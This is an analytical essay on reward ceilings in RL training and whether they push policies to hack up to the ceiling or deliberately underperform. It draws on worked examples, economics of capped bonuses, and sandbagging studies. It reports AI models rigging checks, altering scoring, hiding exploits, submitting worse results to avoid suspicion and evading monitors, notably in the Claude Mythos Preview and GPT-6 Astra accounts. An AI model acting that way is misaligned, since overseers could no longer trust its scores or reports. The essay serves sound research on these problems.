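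In theory, a bounded reward also gives the KL penalty something like a quantilizer's guarantee. The policy that best balances reward against a penalty of strength β multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was. But that limit is already about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their main comparison, it is e^200, which is too large to matter in practice.

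The cap still has to be low enough that most replies reaching it are good. In the example, about 85% of the starting model's replies that score above 2 contain no error, so a policy that learns to reach a cap of 2 will mostly learn from good replies. A cap of 5 would still block the million-point errors, but fewer than one in a thousand of the replies that score above 5 are free of error.

Unlike a flat cap, a penalty for scores above 2 would discourage all the replies in that range, including the 85% that deserve their scores. A penalty for scores above 5 would mostly affect mistaken scores, but it would miss smaller errors. A sensible threshold for a flat cap on a learned score may therefore be unsuitable for a penalty.

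The experiments by Fu and colleagues don't test a penalty on individual replies that score too high, because none of their rewards falls as the score rises. Two of the versions that Moskovitz and colleagues tried come closest, but neither is a clean test. The "exactly" version did best and can push an average score back down, but it limits only averages. The fixed squared penalty did less well, and it also punishes scores that are too low.

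## Why might a ceiling reward deliberate underperformance?

When scores above the ceiling are penalised, a lower score can earn more reward than a higher one, so a policy may learn to fail checks that it could have passed. A cheating policy might do this to avoid exceeding the ceiling, and an honest policy might do it if good work is sometimes penalised because of luck or a badly placed ceiling. A policy might also learn to avoid high scores even on tasks that have no ceiling.

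### Cheating, then failing two checks

In the coding task with a ceiling of 0.8, suppose again that the policy's honest programs score 0.6. Under the cliff, rigging all ten checks earns −1, but rigging all ten and then failing two on purpose earns 0.8, as much as the best honest program could. The penalty deters the cruder hack but leaves hacking up to the ceiling as the policy's highest-reward option.

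GRPO would reinforce hacks that deliberately score below the ceiling. In a group with two honest attempts at 0.6, one full hack and one hack at 0.8, each honest attempt gets an advantage of +0.48, the full hack gets −1.72 and the hack at 0.8 gets +0.76. Training still encourages honest work in this case. But once full hacks have disappeared, a group might contain three honest attempts at 0.6 and one hack at 0.8. The hack then gets +1.73 and each honest attempt gets −0.58, so training pushes the policy away from honest programs.

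Under a flat cap, the policy has no reason to fail the two checks, because a full hack also earns a reward of 0.8. The policy is still rewarded for cheating, but designers can notice the score of 1.0. Under a penalty, those scores gradually disappear while the cheating continues.

This policy holds back on the checks, but it isn't hiding any skill at honest programming. Its honest programs still score 0.6, and they may get worse as training reinforces the hack instead.

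### What the policy has to discover

To hack below the ceiling, a policy needs a way to rig checks, control over how many it rigs, and a way to reach the right total. It could find all three by chance, without understanding the reward rule.

Training can make a rare behaviour common. In *Steering RL Training*, a set of experiments published on the forum LessWrong, a small language model called Qwen 3 4B solved programming problems under GRPO. A loophole let its code replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers, so with 16 answers per problem, about one group in 70 would include a try. That was enough for the model to discover the hack within 80 to 100 training steps, and in the final evaluation it hacked about 79% of the problems.

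That hack replaces all the tests at once, so it tends to produce a perfect score. To score 0.8, it would also have to leave exactly two checks failing by chance. If one hack in a hundred did so, a policy that hacks in 0.09% of its attempts would produce such a hack about once every 110,000 attempts. Meanwhile, the penalty would make full hacks even rarer. With this kind of loophole, a penalty applied from the start might well eliminate hacking before the policy found a version that avoids the penalty.

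Other hacks work one check at a time, so a policy can reach the version with the highest reward much more easily. A policy whose honest program passes six checks could add a special case for one of the failing checks and receive 0.7. A second special case would raise the reward to 0.8, and a third would trigger the penalty. Because each of the first two raises the reward, the policy can get to 0.8 without ever trying a full hack. Special cases are common in practice. When Zhong and colleagues changed a single test in each SWE-bench task, the OpenAI models that cheated mostly did so by adding special cases.

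A policy can more easily hit a target number of passes if it is told which tests failed and can resubmit, because it can count its passes before its last attempt. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. The goal there was to pass every test, but the same information would help a policy pass exactly eight.

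A capable policy might learn to underperform by reasoning rather than by accident. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that models used to find hacks by random exploration, whereas recent ones often reason about how they are evaluated. A policy that can read the checks could notice that two of them contradict the instructions and conclude that a perfect score would look suspicious.

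### Penalising particular checks

Designers could instead give −1 for passing either of the two contradictory checks, whatever the total. This is harder for a cheating policy to get around.

There are 45 ways to fail exactly two of ten checks. Under a ceiling on the total, all 45 earn 0.8. If the penalty applies to the contradictory checks, only one of the 45 is safe. A policy that rigs everything and then fails two checks at random would earn

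(1/45) × 0.8 + (44/45) × (−1) ≈ −0.96

on average. The penalty also catches some cheats with unremarkable totals. The program that returns zero for empty lists, and has faults elsewhere, scored 0.8 and escaped the ceiling. Now it earns −1.

To avoid the penalty, a policy has to identify the contradictory checks. In the coding task, it has to notice that the instructions require an error for an empty list. With a one-off change like those in ImpossibleBench, it has to work out the right answer, which is part of the honest work that cheating would skip. An honest policy doesn't need to identify the contradictory checks, because it fails both by following the instructions.

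Some cheating still gets through. A program could store the answers to the eight legitimate checks and report an error for an empty list. It would score 0.8 and fail both contradictory checks, even though it cannot compute an average. A policy that sees the same task many times might also learn by trial and error which checks to avoid.

### Honest work that goes over by luck

Now suppose the policy is honest and the scoring is partly random. Each of the ten checks is a question with five correct answers, and the key accepts four of them, chosen at random for each attempt. Perfect work therefore passes each check with probability 0.8 and scores 0.8 on average. The designers set the ceiling at 0.8 and give a reward of −1 for any score above it.

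Perfect work goes over the ceiling when it passes nine or ten checks. The binomial formula gives the chances:

P(10 passes) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

P(9 passes) = 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.268

Together that is 37.6%. To find the average reward, start with the average score of 0.8. Scores of 1.0 and 0.9 contribute 1.0 × 0.107 + 0.9 × 0.268 ≈ 0.349 of it. The policy loses this amount and receives −1 in those cases instead:

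0.8 − 0.349 − 0.376 ≈ 0.075

If the policy answers one question wrongly on purpose, it can exceed the ceiling only by passing all nine of the others, which has a probability of 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.134. Its average score is 9 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.72, so its average reward is

0.72 − 0.9 × 0.134 − 0.134 ≈ 0.465

If it fails two on purpose, it can never exceed the ceiling, and it earns 8 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.64. Failing a third would reduce this to 0.56. So an honest policy that knows every answer earns the most reward by getting two wrong. The next table adds the flat cap and the slope with *k* = 2.

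| Checks failed on purpose | Chance of exceeding the ceiling | Average reward, flat cap | Average reward, slope | Average reward, cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6% | 0.752 | 0.655 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 13.4% | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

Although the slope is much gentler, failing one check still gets a slightly higher reward than perfect work whenever *k* is above about 1.3. In the earlier example without noise, *k* had to exceed 1 to deter a perfect hack and 2 to deter a hack that scored 0.9. A slope steep enough to discourage most cheating may therefore also reward holding back.

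Even if the policy couldn't choose which questions to fail, and could only make all its work better or worse, its average reward under the cliff would be highest, at about 0.51, when each check passed about 59% of the time. A policy that started out weak and gradually improved might stop improving there. This wouldn't be sandbagging, because the policy would never have learned to do better, but its score on a later test could be much the same as a sandbagging policy's.

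The underlying mistake is to apply a limit on the average to individual attempts. Setting the ceiling slightly higher, at 0.9, doesn't fix this. Only a score of 1.0 then brings the penalty, but perfect work still averages just 0.585, and failing one question on purpose raises that to 0.72. With 100 questions instead of ten and the same ceiling, perfect work would go over only about 0.2% of the time, and deliberate mistakes would lose more reward than they saved.

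*Steering RL Training* gives some evidence of how mistaken penalties affect a model. In some runs, the monitor that chose which answers to penalise was deliberately made less accurate, so some honest answers lost reward. The less accurate the monitor was, the worse the model became at programming. Performance was also about 2.3% lower when flagged answers were penalised than when they were discarded. The experiments don't show that the model held back on purpose, and it had little reason to, because the simulated errors presumably fell on strong and weak answers alike. A ceiling mistakenly penalises only the highest-scoring answers, so a model could avoid those penalties by doing worse.

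### Ceilings set too low

A ceiling can also penalise honest work without any randomness. Suppose the designers misjudged the two checks in the coding task, and an honest program can pass all ten. Under a cliff at 0.8, the policy's reward rises as it learns to pass six, seven and eight checks, then drops to −1 when it learns to pass a ninth. If it can still write the better program, it gets the most reward by deliberately breaking that program so that it passes only eight checks.

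Setting the ceiling too low does no damage while the policy is weak, so designers are unlikely to notice the error early in training. Later, the penalty for exceeding the ceiling makes scores level off at 0.8, as they would under a correct ceiling, so the data seem to confirm the designers' estimate. Under a flat cap, some attempts might still score 0.9 or 1.0, and anyone who read those programs would find that they were honest.

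With kernels, the same mistake could teach a policy to waste time. Hari and colleagues used a 16-bit limit to check for cheating and a slower limit, which assumed a 32-bit number format, to guide their agents. Suppose the 32-bit limit is 50 time units, the baseline is 100, and an honest 16-bit kernel takes 40. Under a cliff at the 32-bit limit, the kernel earns −1, but if it pauses until 51, it earns 0.98. A cheating program can also pause to hide its use of a saved answer, so a delay alone doesn't show whether a policy has learned to cheat or to slow down honest work.

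Sometimes it isn't clear whether a ceiling is too low. One problem in the KernelBench benchmark multiplies two matrices, takes the largest value in each row, and then subtracts that value's own average from it. The average of a single number is the number itself, so the result is always zero. A kernel that skips the multiplication and writes zeros is correct for every possible input, and runs far faster than the hardware could carry out all the steps. Hari and colleagues accept that someone could defend this as a valid optimisation, but it isn't the program the problem was meant to elicit, and they left the problem out of their tests. As with the kernel that skipped the scoring for short texts, a cliff would reward doing the unnecessary work more than skipping it.

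Many legitimate maximums are estimates. If people disagree about how to label an image, no classifier can match every label. The lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it from how uncertain the labels are, and suggests that some image classifiers have reached or nearly reached it on standard datasets. For such classifiers, a small error in the estimate could determine whether honest work earns full reward or a penalty.

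An experiment in digital evolution shows how selection can respond to a limit on real improvement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how a researcher named Ofria studied self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. He wanted to stop mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster, so his system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. The parent's rate therefore acted as a ceiling on the mutant's rate.

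The copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves during the test. When Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, the programs evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. This happened without the programs planning anything or knowing the rule, because deletion removed the ones that showed their full speed in the test.

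### Could a policy learn to avoid high scores in general?

In the cases described so far, the policy holds back only where doing so increases its reward. It would be more worrying if a ceiling taught the policy to treat high scores as dangerous, because it might then hold back on other tasks or in tests of its abilities. This is a hypothesis, and there are arguments for and against it.

The training data may not distinguish between avoiding reward hacking and deliberately underperforming, which is one reason to take the risk of sandbagging seriously. In the coding task, a policy can avoid the penalty by following either the rule "don't rig the checks" or the rule "don't pass more than eight checks". Designers want it to learn the first, but both fit the rewards equally well. The rules differ only on tasks where honest work can score above 0.8.

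If training includes tasks where a policy could honestly score 1.0, it should correct a policy that stops at 0.8. Stopping there loses 0.2 of reward, so GRPO will favour attempts that score higher. Ofria's programs fit this argument, because they held back in the test and kept improving outside it, where speed was still rewarded. A general aversion to high scores would therefore be most likely to last where no reward corrects it, such as in a capability test after training.

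There is better evidence that a model which believes high scores are dangerous will act on that belief. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a model that learned from synthetic training documents that evaluators would penalise high performance. It then answered data-analysis questions, each with a note that a high score would count as a sign of dangerous ability. The share of questions on which it underperformed rose from 43% to 96%. But the belief came from documents, and the threat was explicit in the note. The hypothesis also requires a policy to form such a belief from numerical rewards, which this experiment doesn't test.

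An agent can also hold back in a capability test for a reason unrelated to earlier training on ceilings. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models an agent in a safety evaluation. In each of 50 rounds, the agent picks one of five actions, whose average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. Higher scores indicate more danger, but the agent also values them. If its total reaches a threshold, it loses everything it has earned and gets nothing more. Otherwise, it goes on to a further period without supervision.

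An agent that always chose its favourite action would total about 3,920 on average over the evaluation, well above the thresholds of 200 and 1,000 that Dyer and colleagues tried. If the later period lasts 100 rounds, staying below the threshold lets the agent earn about 7,840 from its favourite action in that period. With the threshold at 1,000, the optimal agent plays its favourite for roughly five to ten rounds and then switches to a mixture of worse actions. With the threshold at 200, it has to use the action that averages only 2.4 sooner and more often.

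The threshold in this model works like a ceiling deliberately set below the agent's ability. The optimal agent holds back because it knows the rules and values what comes afterwards. A low test score after training with a ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling caused the low score.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when designers change the task or the reward.

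| Change | Hacking below the ceiling | Avoiding a faulty ceiling | Avoiding high scores in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the checks impossible to rig | Score falls to the honest level | No change | No change |
| Correct the ceiling and continue training | Cheating continues | Score rises | Score rises on these tasks, but perhaps not on others |
| Give the policy a new kind of task with no ceiling | Cheats without holding back, if it can | Makes a full honest effort | Holds back |

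Testing the policy on a new task is the most direct test of the general hypothesis, but it needs a comparison with a second policy trained the same way without the penalty. If both score equally badly, the ceiling is probably not responsible. Researchers could also compare a policy trained under a correct ceiling with one trained under a ceiling that often penalised honest work, since the second would have had a stronger incentive to avoid high scores.

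To show that a policy was underperforming deliberately, researchers would have to show that it still had the ability it wasn't using and had not simply failed to learn. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) discusses a method from clinical psychology that looks for scores below chance. On 100 true-or-false questions, someone who is guessing will get 35 or fewer right less than 0.2% of the time, so a person who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But the method didn't transfer well to small language models. When told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The method would also miss a policy that deliberately lowered its score from 90% to 80%, because 80% is still far above chance.

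### When holding back never pays

The two faulty-ceiling problems disappear if the ceiling equals the legitimate maximum and the scoring has no randomness. Honest work can then never exceed the ceiling, so its reward is always its score, and an honest policy never gains by holding back. For example, if the ceiling is 0.8, a policy that could honestly score 0.8 but deliberately scores 0.7 loses 0.1, however harsh the penalty above the ceiling is.

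Under a flat cap, the reward is min(*s*, *c*), so a higher score never gets a lower reward, even if the ceiling is wrong. This holds when scoring is random too, because failing a check on purpose can only lower the score the policy would otherwise have got, so it can't raise the reward in any single case or on average. GRPO also preserves the order, because within a group a higher reward never gets a lower advantage.

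This guarantee covers only the part of the reward that depends on the score. Suppose that training also subtracts 0.01 for every 100 tokens, to discourage rambling, and that the designers have set a flat cap at 0.8 on a task where honest work can reach 1.0. If passing the ninth check takes 500 more tokens, the model loses 0.05 and gains nothing, so it gets the most reward by stopping at eight checks. The cap itself doesn't penalise the better program, but it removes the reward that would have outweighed the length penalty.

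Even without such drawbacks, a reward that levels off gives a policy less incentive to improve. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which AI agents search for faster kernels for NVIDIA's benchmark. The researchers rejected the benchmark's SOL score as the reward because it flattens out at high speedups, and used the speedup over the baseline instead. If the fastest possible kernel is ten times as fast as the baseline, doubling the baseline's speed adds 0.19 to the SOL score, while doubling from five to ten times the baseline's speed adds only 0.10. With a flat cap below five times, that second doubling would add nothing.

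Even a perfectly accurate penalty does not eliminate hacking below the ceiling, because the guarantee covers only honest policies. A flat cap removes the incentive to fail the two checks but not the incentive to cheat.

The general hypothesis could also hold under an accurate penalty, but only for a policy that has sometimes cheated. A policy that was always honest would never have been penalised, so it could not have learned from the penalty. A policy that rigged all ten checks early in training would have lost reward every time it scored 1.0, and might have learned to avoid the high score instead of the cheating. Under a flat cap, no policy loses reward by scoring higher, so it would have no reason, based on reward, to treat high scores as dangerous.

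## Do people and language models hold back when high scores cost them?

Economists have studied how employees respond when their bonuses are capped. A capped bonus resembles a flat cap on a training reward, because results beyond the maximum earn nothing extra. More recently, AI researchers have tested whether language models do worse when told that a high score would have a bad consequence. These tests are closer to an over-ceiling penalty, because a higher score would make the outcome worse.

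### Managers with capped bonuses

Bonus plans for senior managers often pay nothing until profit reaches a threshold, and nothing extra beyond a maximum. Suppose a manager gets 2% of her company's profit above $50 million, and the bonus stops growing once profit reaches $100 million. Her bonus is zero if profit is $40 million, $600,000 if it is $80 million, and $1 million if it is $100 million or more.

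She can also choose, within limits, the year in which some of the profit appears. Company accounts contain accruals, which record income or costs at a different time from the cash payments. One example is an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay their bills. A pessimistic estimate lowers this year's profit and raises next year's if the customers do pay.

The table shows how much she could gain by moving $20 million between this year and next.

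| Actual profit, this year and next | Total bonus without shifting | Reported profit after shifting | Total bonus after shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120m, $80m | $1.6m | $100m, $100m | $2.0m |
| $40m, $80m | $0.6m | $20m, $100m | $1.0m |
| $70m, $40m | $0.4m | $90m, $20m | $0.8m |

In the first row, reporting a higher profit wouldn't reduce the manager's bonus, but she still does better by reporting less, because the surplus $20 million adds nothing to her bonus this year and would add $0.4 million next year. In the second row, she has already missed this year's bonus, so she lowers this year's reported profit further to raise next year's, which accountants call a big bath.

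Earlier research had assumed that bonus plans always encourage managers to report more income. In *The effect of bonus schemes on accounting decisions*, Healy (1985) argued that the plans can also encourage them to report less. According to *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, he found that chief executives used accruals to lower income when earnings were below the plan's threshold or above its maximum.

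*Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings* (Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan, 1995) later reproduced only some of Healy's findings. Gaver and colleagues, also in 1995, found the opposite pattern to Healy's, which suggested that managers were smoothing income by making good years look worse and bad years look better.

Smoothing and the big bath predict different behaviour in bad years, but in a very good year both predict that a manager will report less than the company earned. So even if income-lowering accruals are common above the bonus maximum, they don't prove that the maximum caused them. A manager who dislikes volatile results would do much the same without a cap.

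### Salespeople with quotas

Moving profit between years changes the accounts, but not necessarily how much anyone works or sells. Nair and Misra's (2010) study of sales pay, *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, deals more directly with effort. They worked for several years with a large contact lens manufacturer in the United States. They had complete details of the pay plans and sales of 87 salespeople over three years, and used their model to improve the company's sales contracts.

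In their model, a company can't see how hard its salespeople work, so it pays them for results. The model calculates how much effort is worthwhile for a salesperson at each point, given how close she is to her quota and how her results will affect her later pay. The researchers solved the model by dynamic programming, which typically begins with the last decision and works backwards.

Suppose a salesperson gets a bonus for selling 100 boxes of lenses in a quarter. If she has sold 100 by the end of the second month, another sale in the third month earns no bonus, but the same sale a few weeks later would count towards the next quarter, so she has a reason to delay it. If she has sold only 30, she may give up on this quarter. In both cases the company could get more sales by paying the same amount for every box.

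Rigoglioso (2011), in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that discusses Nair's research, reports that one Fortune 500 company's sales rose by $1 million a month when it removed its quotas. This is a before-and-after comparison at a single company. It measures the effect of removing quotas, so it doesn't show how much a ceiling on pay alone would reduce sales.

### Good results that raise the next target

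Employees may also hold back because doing well now will make their job harder later. Under central planning, a factory that met or exceeded its target could expect a higher target in later years. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager's choice of output as a series of decisions under uncertainty, in which each year's output affects later targets. The manager has to weigh the reward for extra output now against the higher targets that will follow.

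A simplified version shows how much the incentive can shrink. Suppose a factory manager earns 1 point for each unit produced above the target. After each year, the planners move the target 30% of the way towards that year's output. One extra unit this year earns 1 point now, but raises next year's target by 0.3 units, the following year's by 0.21, and the one after that by 0.147. Each increase takes the same number of points off that year's bonus.

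If the manager stays forever and cares about all years equally, the losses add up to exactly 1 point, and the extra unit earns him nothing. If he discounts later bonuses by a rate *r* each year, and the target moves by a fraction λ of the gap, the part of the reward he keeps is

*r* / (*r* + λ)

With *r* = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the manager keeps a quarter of a point for each extra unit. A manager who will retire at the end of the year keeps the whole point because he has no later targets to meet.

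Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people hold back when high output would lead to worse terms. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments in which firms didn't know everything their workers knew, and could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. When there was no competition in the labour market, they observed substantial ratchet effects, with workers restricting output to avoid these responses. Competition almost eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

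The effect is harder to measure outside the laboratory. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) used a dynamic model to show that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where there isn't one. They proposed a new test for studying senior managers, whose incentives might differ from those of factory or sales staff.

### Would a policy in training do the same?

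A salesperson who stops early saves time and effort. A policy gets no such benefit from doing less, because it doesn't get tired and ordinary training rewards don't penalise extra work. The exception is training that penalises long answers.

A policy also usually can't carry success over to a later task. GRPO scores each attempt at a task separately, so a policy that could pass ten checks but passes only eight doesn't get credit for the other two on its next task. In this respect, it is like the factory manager in his last year. The manager in the first row of the table reports less profit only because she can use the surplus in another year, so the bonus studies give little reason to expect that a flat cap on a single task would make a policy hold back.

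GRPO has something like a ratchet, because the group average that each attempt has to beat rises as the policy improves. A score of 0.7 is above average when the group averages 0.6, but below average once the policy has improved and the group averages 0.8. But GRPO doesn't penalise an attempt for raising the average that later attempts have to beat. If the policy held back on three attempts and scored 0.6 on each, but scored 0.8 on a fourth, GRPO would reinforce the fourth. This is loosely like the competition in experiments by Charness and colleagues, where a worker who held back had to contend with rivals.

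Longer tasks can give models the same opportunity that managers have to save results for a later period. Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs in two sessions and earns one point per fix, up to 10 points per session. It finds 14 bugs in the first session and will find another 6 in the second. If it fixes each bug immediately, it earns 10 + 6 = 16 points. If it leaves 4 of the first 14 for the second session, it earns 10 + 10 = 20. A single cap of 20 points on the whole task would remove this incentive.

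A ratchet can also arise within one task, if the reward depends on how much the agent improves its own work. An agent that submits a first version of a program scoring 0.7 and a final version scoring 0.8 has improved by 0.1. If it deliberately submitted a first version scoring 0.3, the improvement would be 0.5, and it would earn five times as much for the same final program.

An over-ceiling penalty reduces a policy's reward when its score exceeds the ceiling, so the policy can gain by scoring lower even if it saves no effort and moves nothing to a later task. The bonus plan in the example never paid a manager less because profit was too high in a single year, so evidence from pay caps probably understates the incentive to hold back under this kind of ceiling.

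Employees also know how their bonus scheme works and can plan around it from the first day. A policy may have to discover the scoring rule by trial and error, unless its instructions describe the rule or it can infer it. Tests that state the consequences of a score remove this obstacle for language models.

### Models that know a high score has a cost

In the simplest tests, researchers ask a model to underperform. Van der Weij and colleagues, in *AI Sandbagging* (2024), prompted leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities but normally on tests of harmless ones. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), one prompt told the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. Under control instructions, the model readily gave the right answers, so it must have known them.

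Van der Weij and colleagues also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password. The models kept hiding them on tests not used in that training, including WMDP, which covers knowledge relevant to weapons. These results show that a model can underperform selectively when researchers tell it or train it to, but not that it would choose to on its own.

A later test gave the model a reason to underperform instead of an instruction. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes the design, apparently from a December 2024 arithmetic test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The prompt gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research, and stated that developers would not deploy it if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without this threshold, and wrote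 in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

In the control condition, the model had the same goal but no threshold, so neither the goal nor the questions can explain the lower score. The model's written reasoning also makes confusion an unlikely explanation, although such reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acted.

The model's reason for underperforming is less clear. It may have held back to get deployed, so that it could pursue the goal in its prompt. But it might also have taken the threshold as a hint that it was supposed to score below 50%. Researchers could help separate these explanations by keeping the threshold but giving the model a goal that deployment would not serve. The model would then have no reason to protect its deployment, so continued underperformance would suggest that it was following a hint.

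The exact score could help too. Suppose a model could answer all ten questions on a test. If it were aiming to give as many correct answers as possible while staying under the threshold, it would get exactly five right. If it had just become careless, with a 50% chance of getting each question right, it would still go over the threshold about 38% of the time. A score of zero would also be below the threshold, but wouldn't suggest that the model was trying to balance the two aims.

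*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides more recent evidence that cues in a prompt are enough to make models underperform. Its models did so when the prompt described the consequences of an evaluation, without prior training in deception. By contrast, the model in *Propensities Please* had learned from training documents that evaluators would penalise high performance.

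The paper recommends testing a model under a range of prompts, because a result from a single set-up may not represent its behaviour elsewhere. Neither a low score under one threatening prompt nor full effort under a neutral one shows whether the model generally tends to hold back.

It also suggests that models may be more likely to write down their real reasoning when they underperform strategically than when they make ordinary mistakes. If so, reading their reasoning is a sensible way to look for sandbagging, at least in models that still reason openly.

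### A thousand transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview

Developers now check major models for sandbagging before release and report the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. For example, OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both have a section on sandbagging that includes outside tests by Apollo Research.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the results of such a check in unusual detail. Nobody had told the model to hold back. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of underperformance in 1,000 transcripts from their tests of dangerous abilities. Of these, 403 came from the final model and covered everything except biology. The other 597 came from biology tests of a version that Anthropic had trained not to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

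Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and separately for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then reviewed the twenty transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that scored above a low threshold on either scale. All twenty came from the final model's attempts at AI research tasks.

| What the review found | Cases |
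|---|---|
| The model found a way to cheat, rejected it on ethical grounds and submitted a worse-scoring answer | 4 |
| It considered rejecting a cheat but submitted the cheating answer | 2 |
| It kept to limits in its original instructions although automatic messages urged it to do more | 4 |
| It submitted a good answer and then refused to take part | 5 |
| It refused at once | 1 |
| It altered the scoring system to give perfect scores | 2 |
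| Part of a long transcript was misleading or inconclusive | 2 |
| It submitted a worse result to look less suspicious | 1 |

(The cases add up to 21, so Anthropic may have counted one transcript twice.)

Anthropic classed only the last case as possible sandbagging. One case among the final model's 403 transcripts is a rate of about 0.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01% to 1.4%. The true rate could be higher still if the model sometimes held back without leaving signs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recognise.

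Eight of the other cases show why a low score on its own is poor evidence of sandbagging. In four of them, the model chose a lower score because the easy way to score higher was unfair. On some tasks, this meant scoring zero instead of passing. Designers hope a reward ceiling will teach this behaviour. In the other four, the model made only some of the possible improvements because it was following instructions to do so.

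### The result that looked too good

In the case of possible sandbagging, the task was to train a prediction model on one set of data and submit its predictions for another. Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers, which it wasn't supposed to have, and used them to build several unfairly accurate sets of predictions. It then considered which set to submit.

The measure was mean squared error, where lower is better. One option had an error close to zero, another had 0.89, and a third had 3.71. The model wrote in its reasoning that an error near zero might look like cheating if a person checked. After reconsidering several times, it submitted the predictions with an error of 0.89.

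Lowering the result didn't reduce the model's score, because the task was scored pass or fail and, by the model's estimate, even 3.71 was good enough to pass. A pass mark works like a flat cap, since every result beyond it earns the same reward. A flat cap neither rewards nor penalises hiding a perfect hack, but a model might have another reason to hide one if it predicts that someone will read its results.

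Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found the test data in a time-series forecasting task and trained on it, which sounds like the same task. The model's best valid error there was 4.55, and earlier Claude models reached 5.71 and 5.8. If it is the same task, all three options were better than any valid result so far, and a limit based on past results would have flagged all of them. But the best valid result so far isn't necessarily the best possible, so a later model might reach 3.71 without cheating.

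Anthropic doesn't regard this as a central example of sandbagging. The model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to seem less capable. The model had also read a comment in the task's source code that described the exploit as something agents might use and as an interesting capability to observe. It took the comment as a possible sign that the exploit was acceptable.

Even so, Anthropic found the pattern concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models. The company says this may be because those models found fewer opportunities to cheat.

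An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview did something similar during internal use. It was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that value without saying where it came from. It also gave a wider confidence interval than it needed, because a very narrow one would have looked suspicious.

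Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity in this episode and found no sign of concern when it ran the search, which suggests that the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, patterns associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active. This supports the evidence from the model's explicit reasoning about suspicion, although such patterns don't prove what a model intends.

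The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that automatic monitoring found clear cover-ups like this in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The monitoring found no clear cases in the final version of the model, but the rate might be higher when the opportunity to cover something up is more obvious.

The model did not generally avoid good results either. In one session, a user asked it to make some code run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to try to get a lucky time. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a typical time of about 7.58.

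### Did training teach the concealment?

Anthropic also compared Claude Mythos Preview with the same model before post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The researchers collected transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved and cut each one off just before the misbehaviour. They then had both versions continue from that point and measured how often each misbehaved in the same way.

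Cheating on tasks was among the behaviours that post-training increased most, while deception and concealment became slightly less common. So whatever rewards Anthropic used seem to have encouraged cheating without making the model more inclined to hide it.

The comparison is limited because the cut-off transcripts contained text written by the trained model, which may have steered the earlier version towards bad behaviour that it would not have started on its own. Anthropic also says that it is hard to define how an untrained model would naturally behave during a long coding task. The results don't isolate the effect of any one reward rule, so they can't show what a ceiling would have done.

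Counting such cases may become harder as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could also underperform on purpose without being detected. The tests didn't measure how often it does this in normal use, but these findings make a transcript with no mention of holding back weaker evidence of full effort than it used to be.

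### A threshold in a prompt and a ceiling in training

The prompted tests show that language models can hold back when they are told that a high score will have bad consequences. The tests don't show that a reward ceiling teaches a model to hold back, because a prompt and a training reward work differently.

In the arithmetic test, the model did better without the sentence about the threshold. A model that had learned from a reward ceiling to avoid high scores in general would hold back with or without that sentence, so comparing the two scores could miss the habit entirely.

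The model in the arithmetic test also had to act as if the consequence mattered. Training on a badly designed reward could make a model hold back even if it has no preferences about deployment, has no information about the ceiling, and ignores every threat in its prompt.

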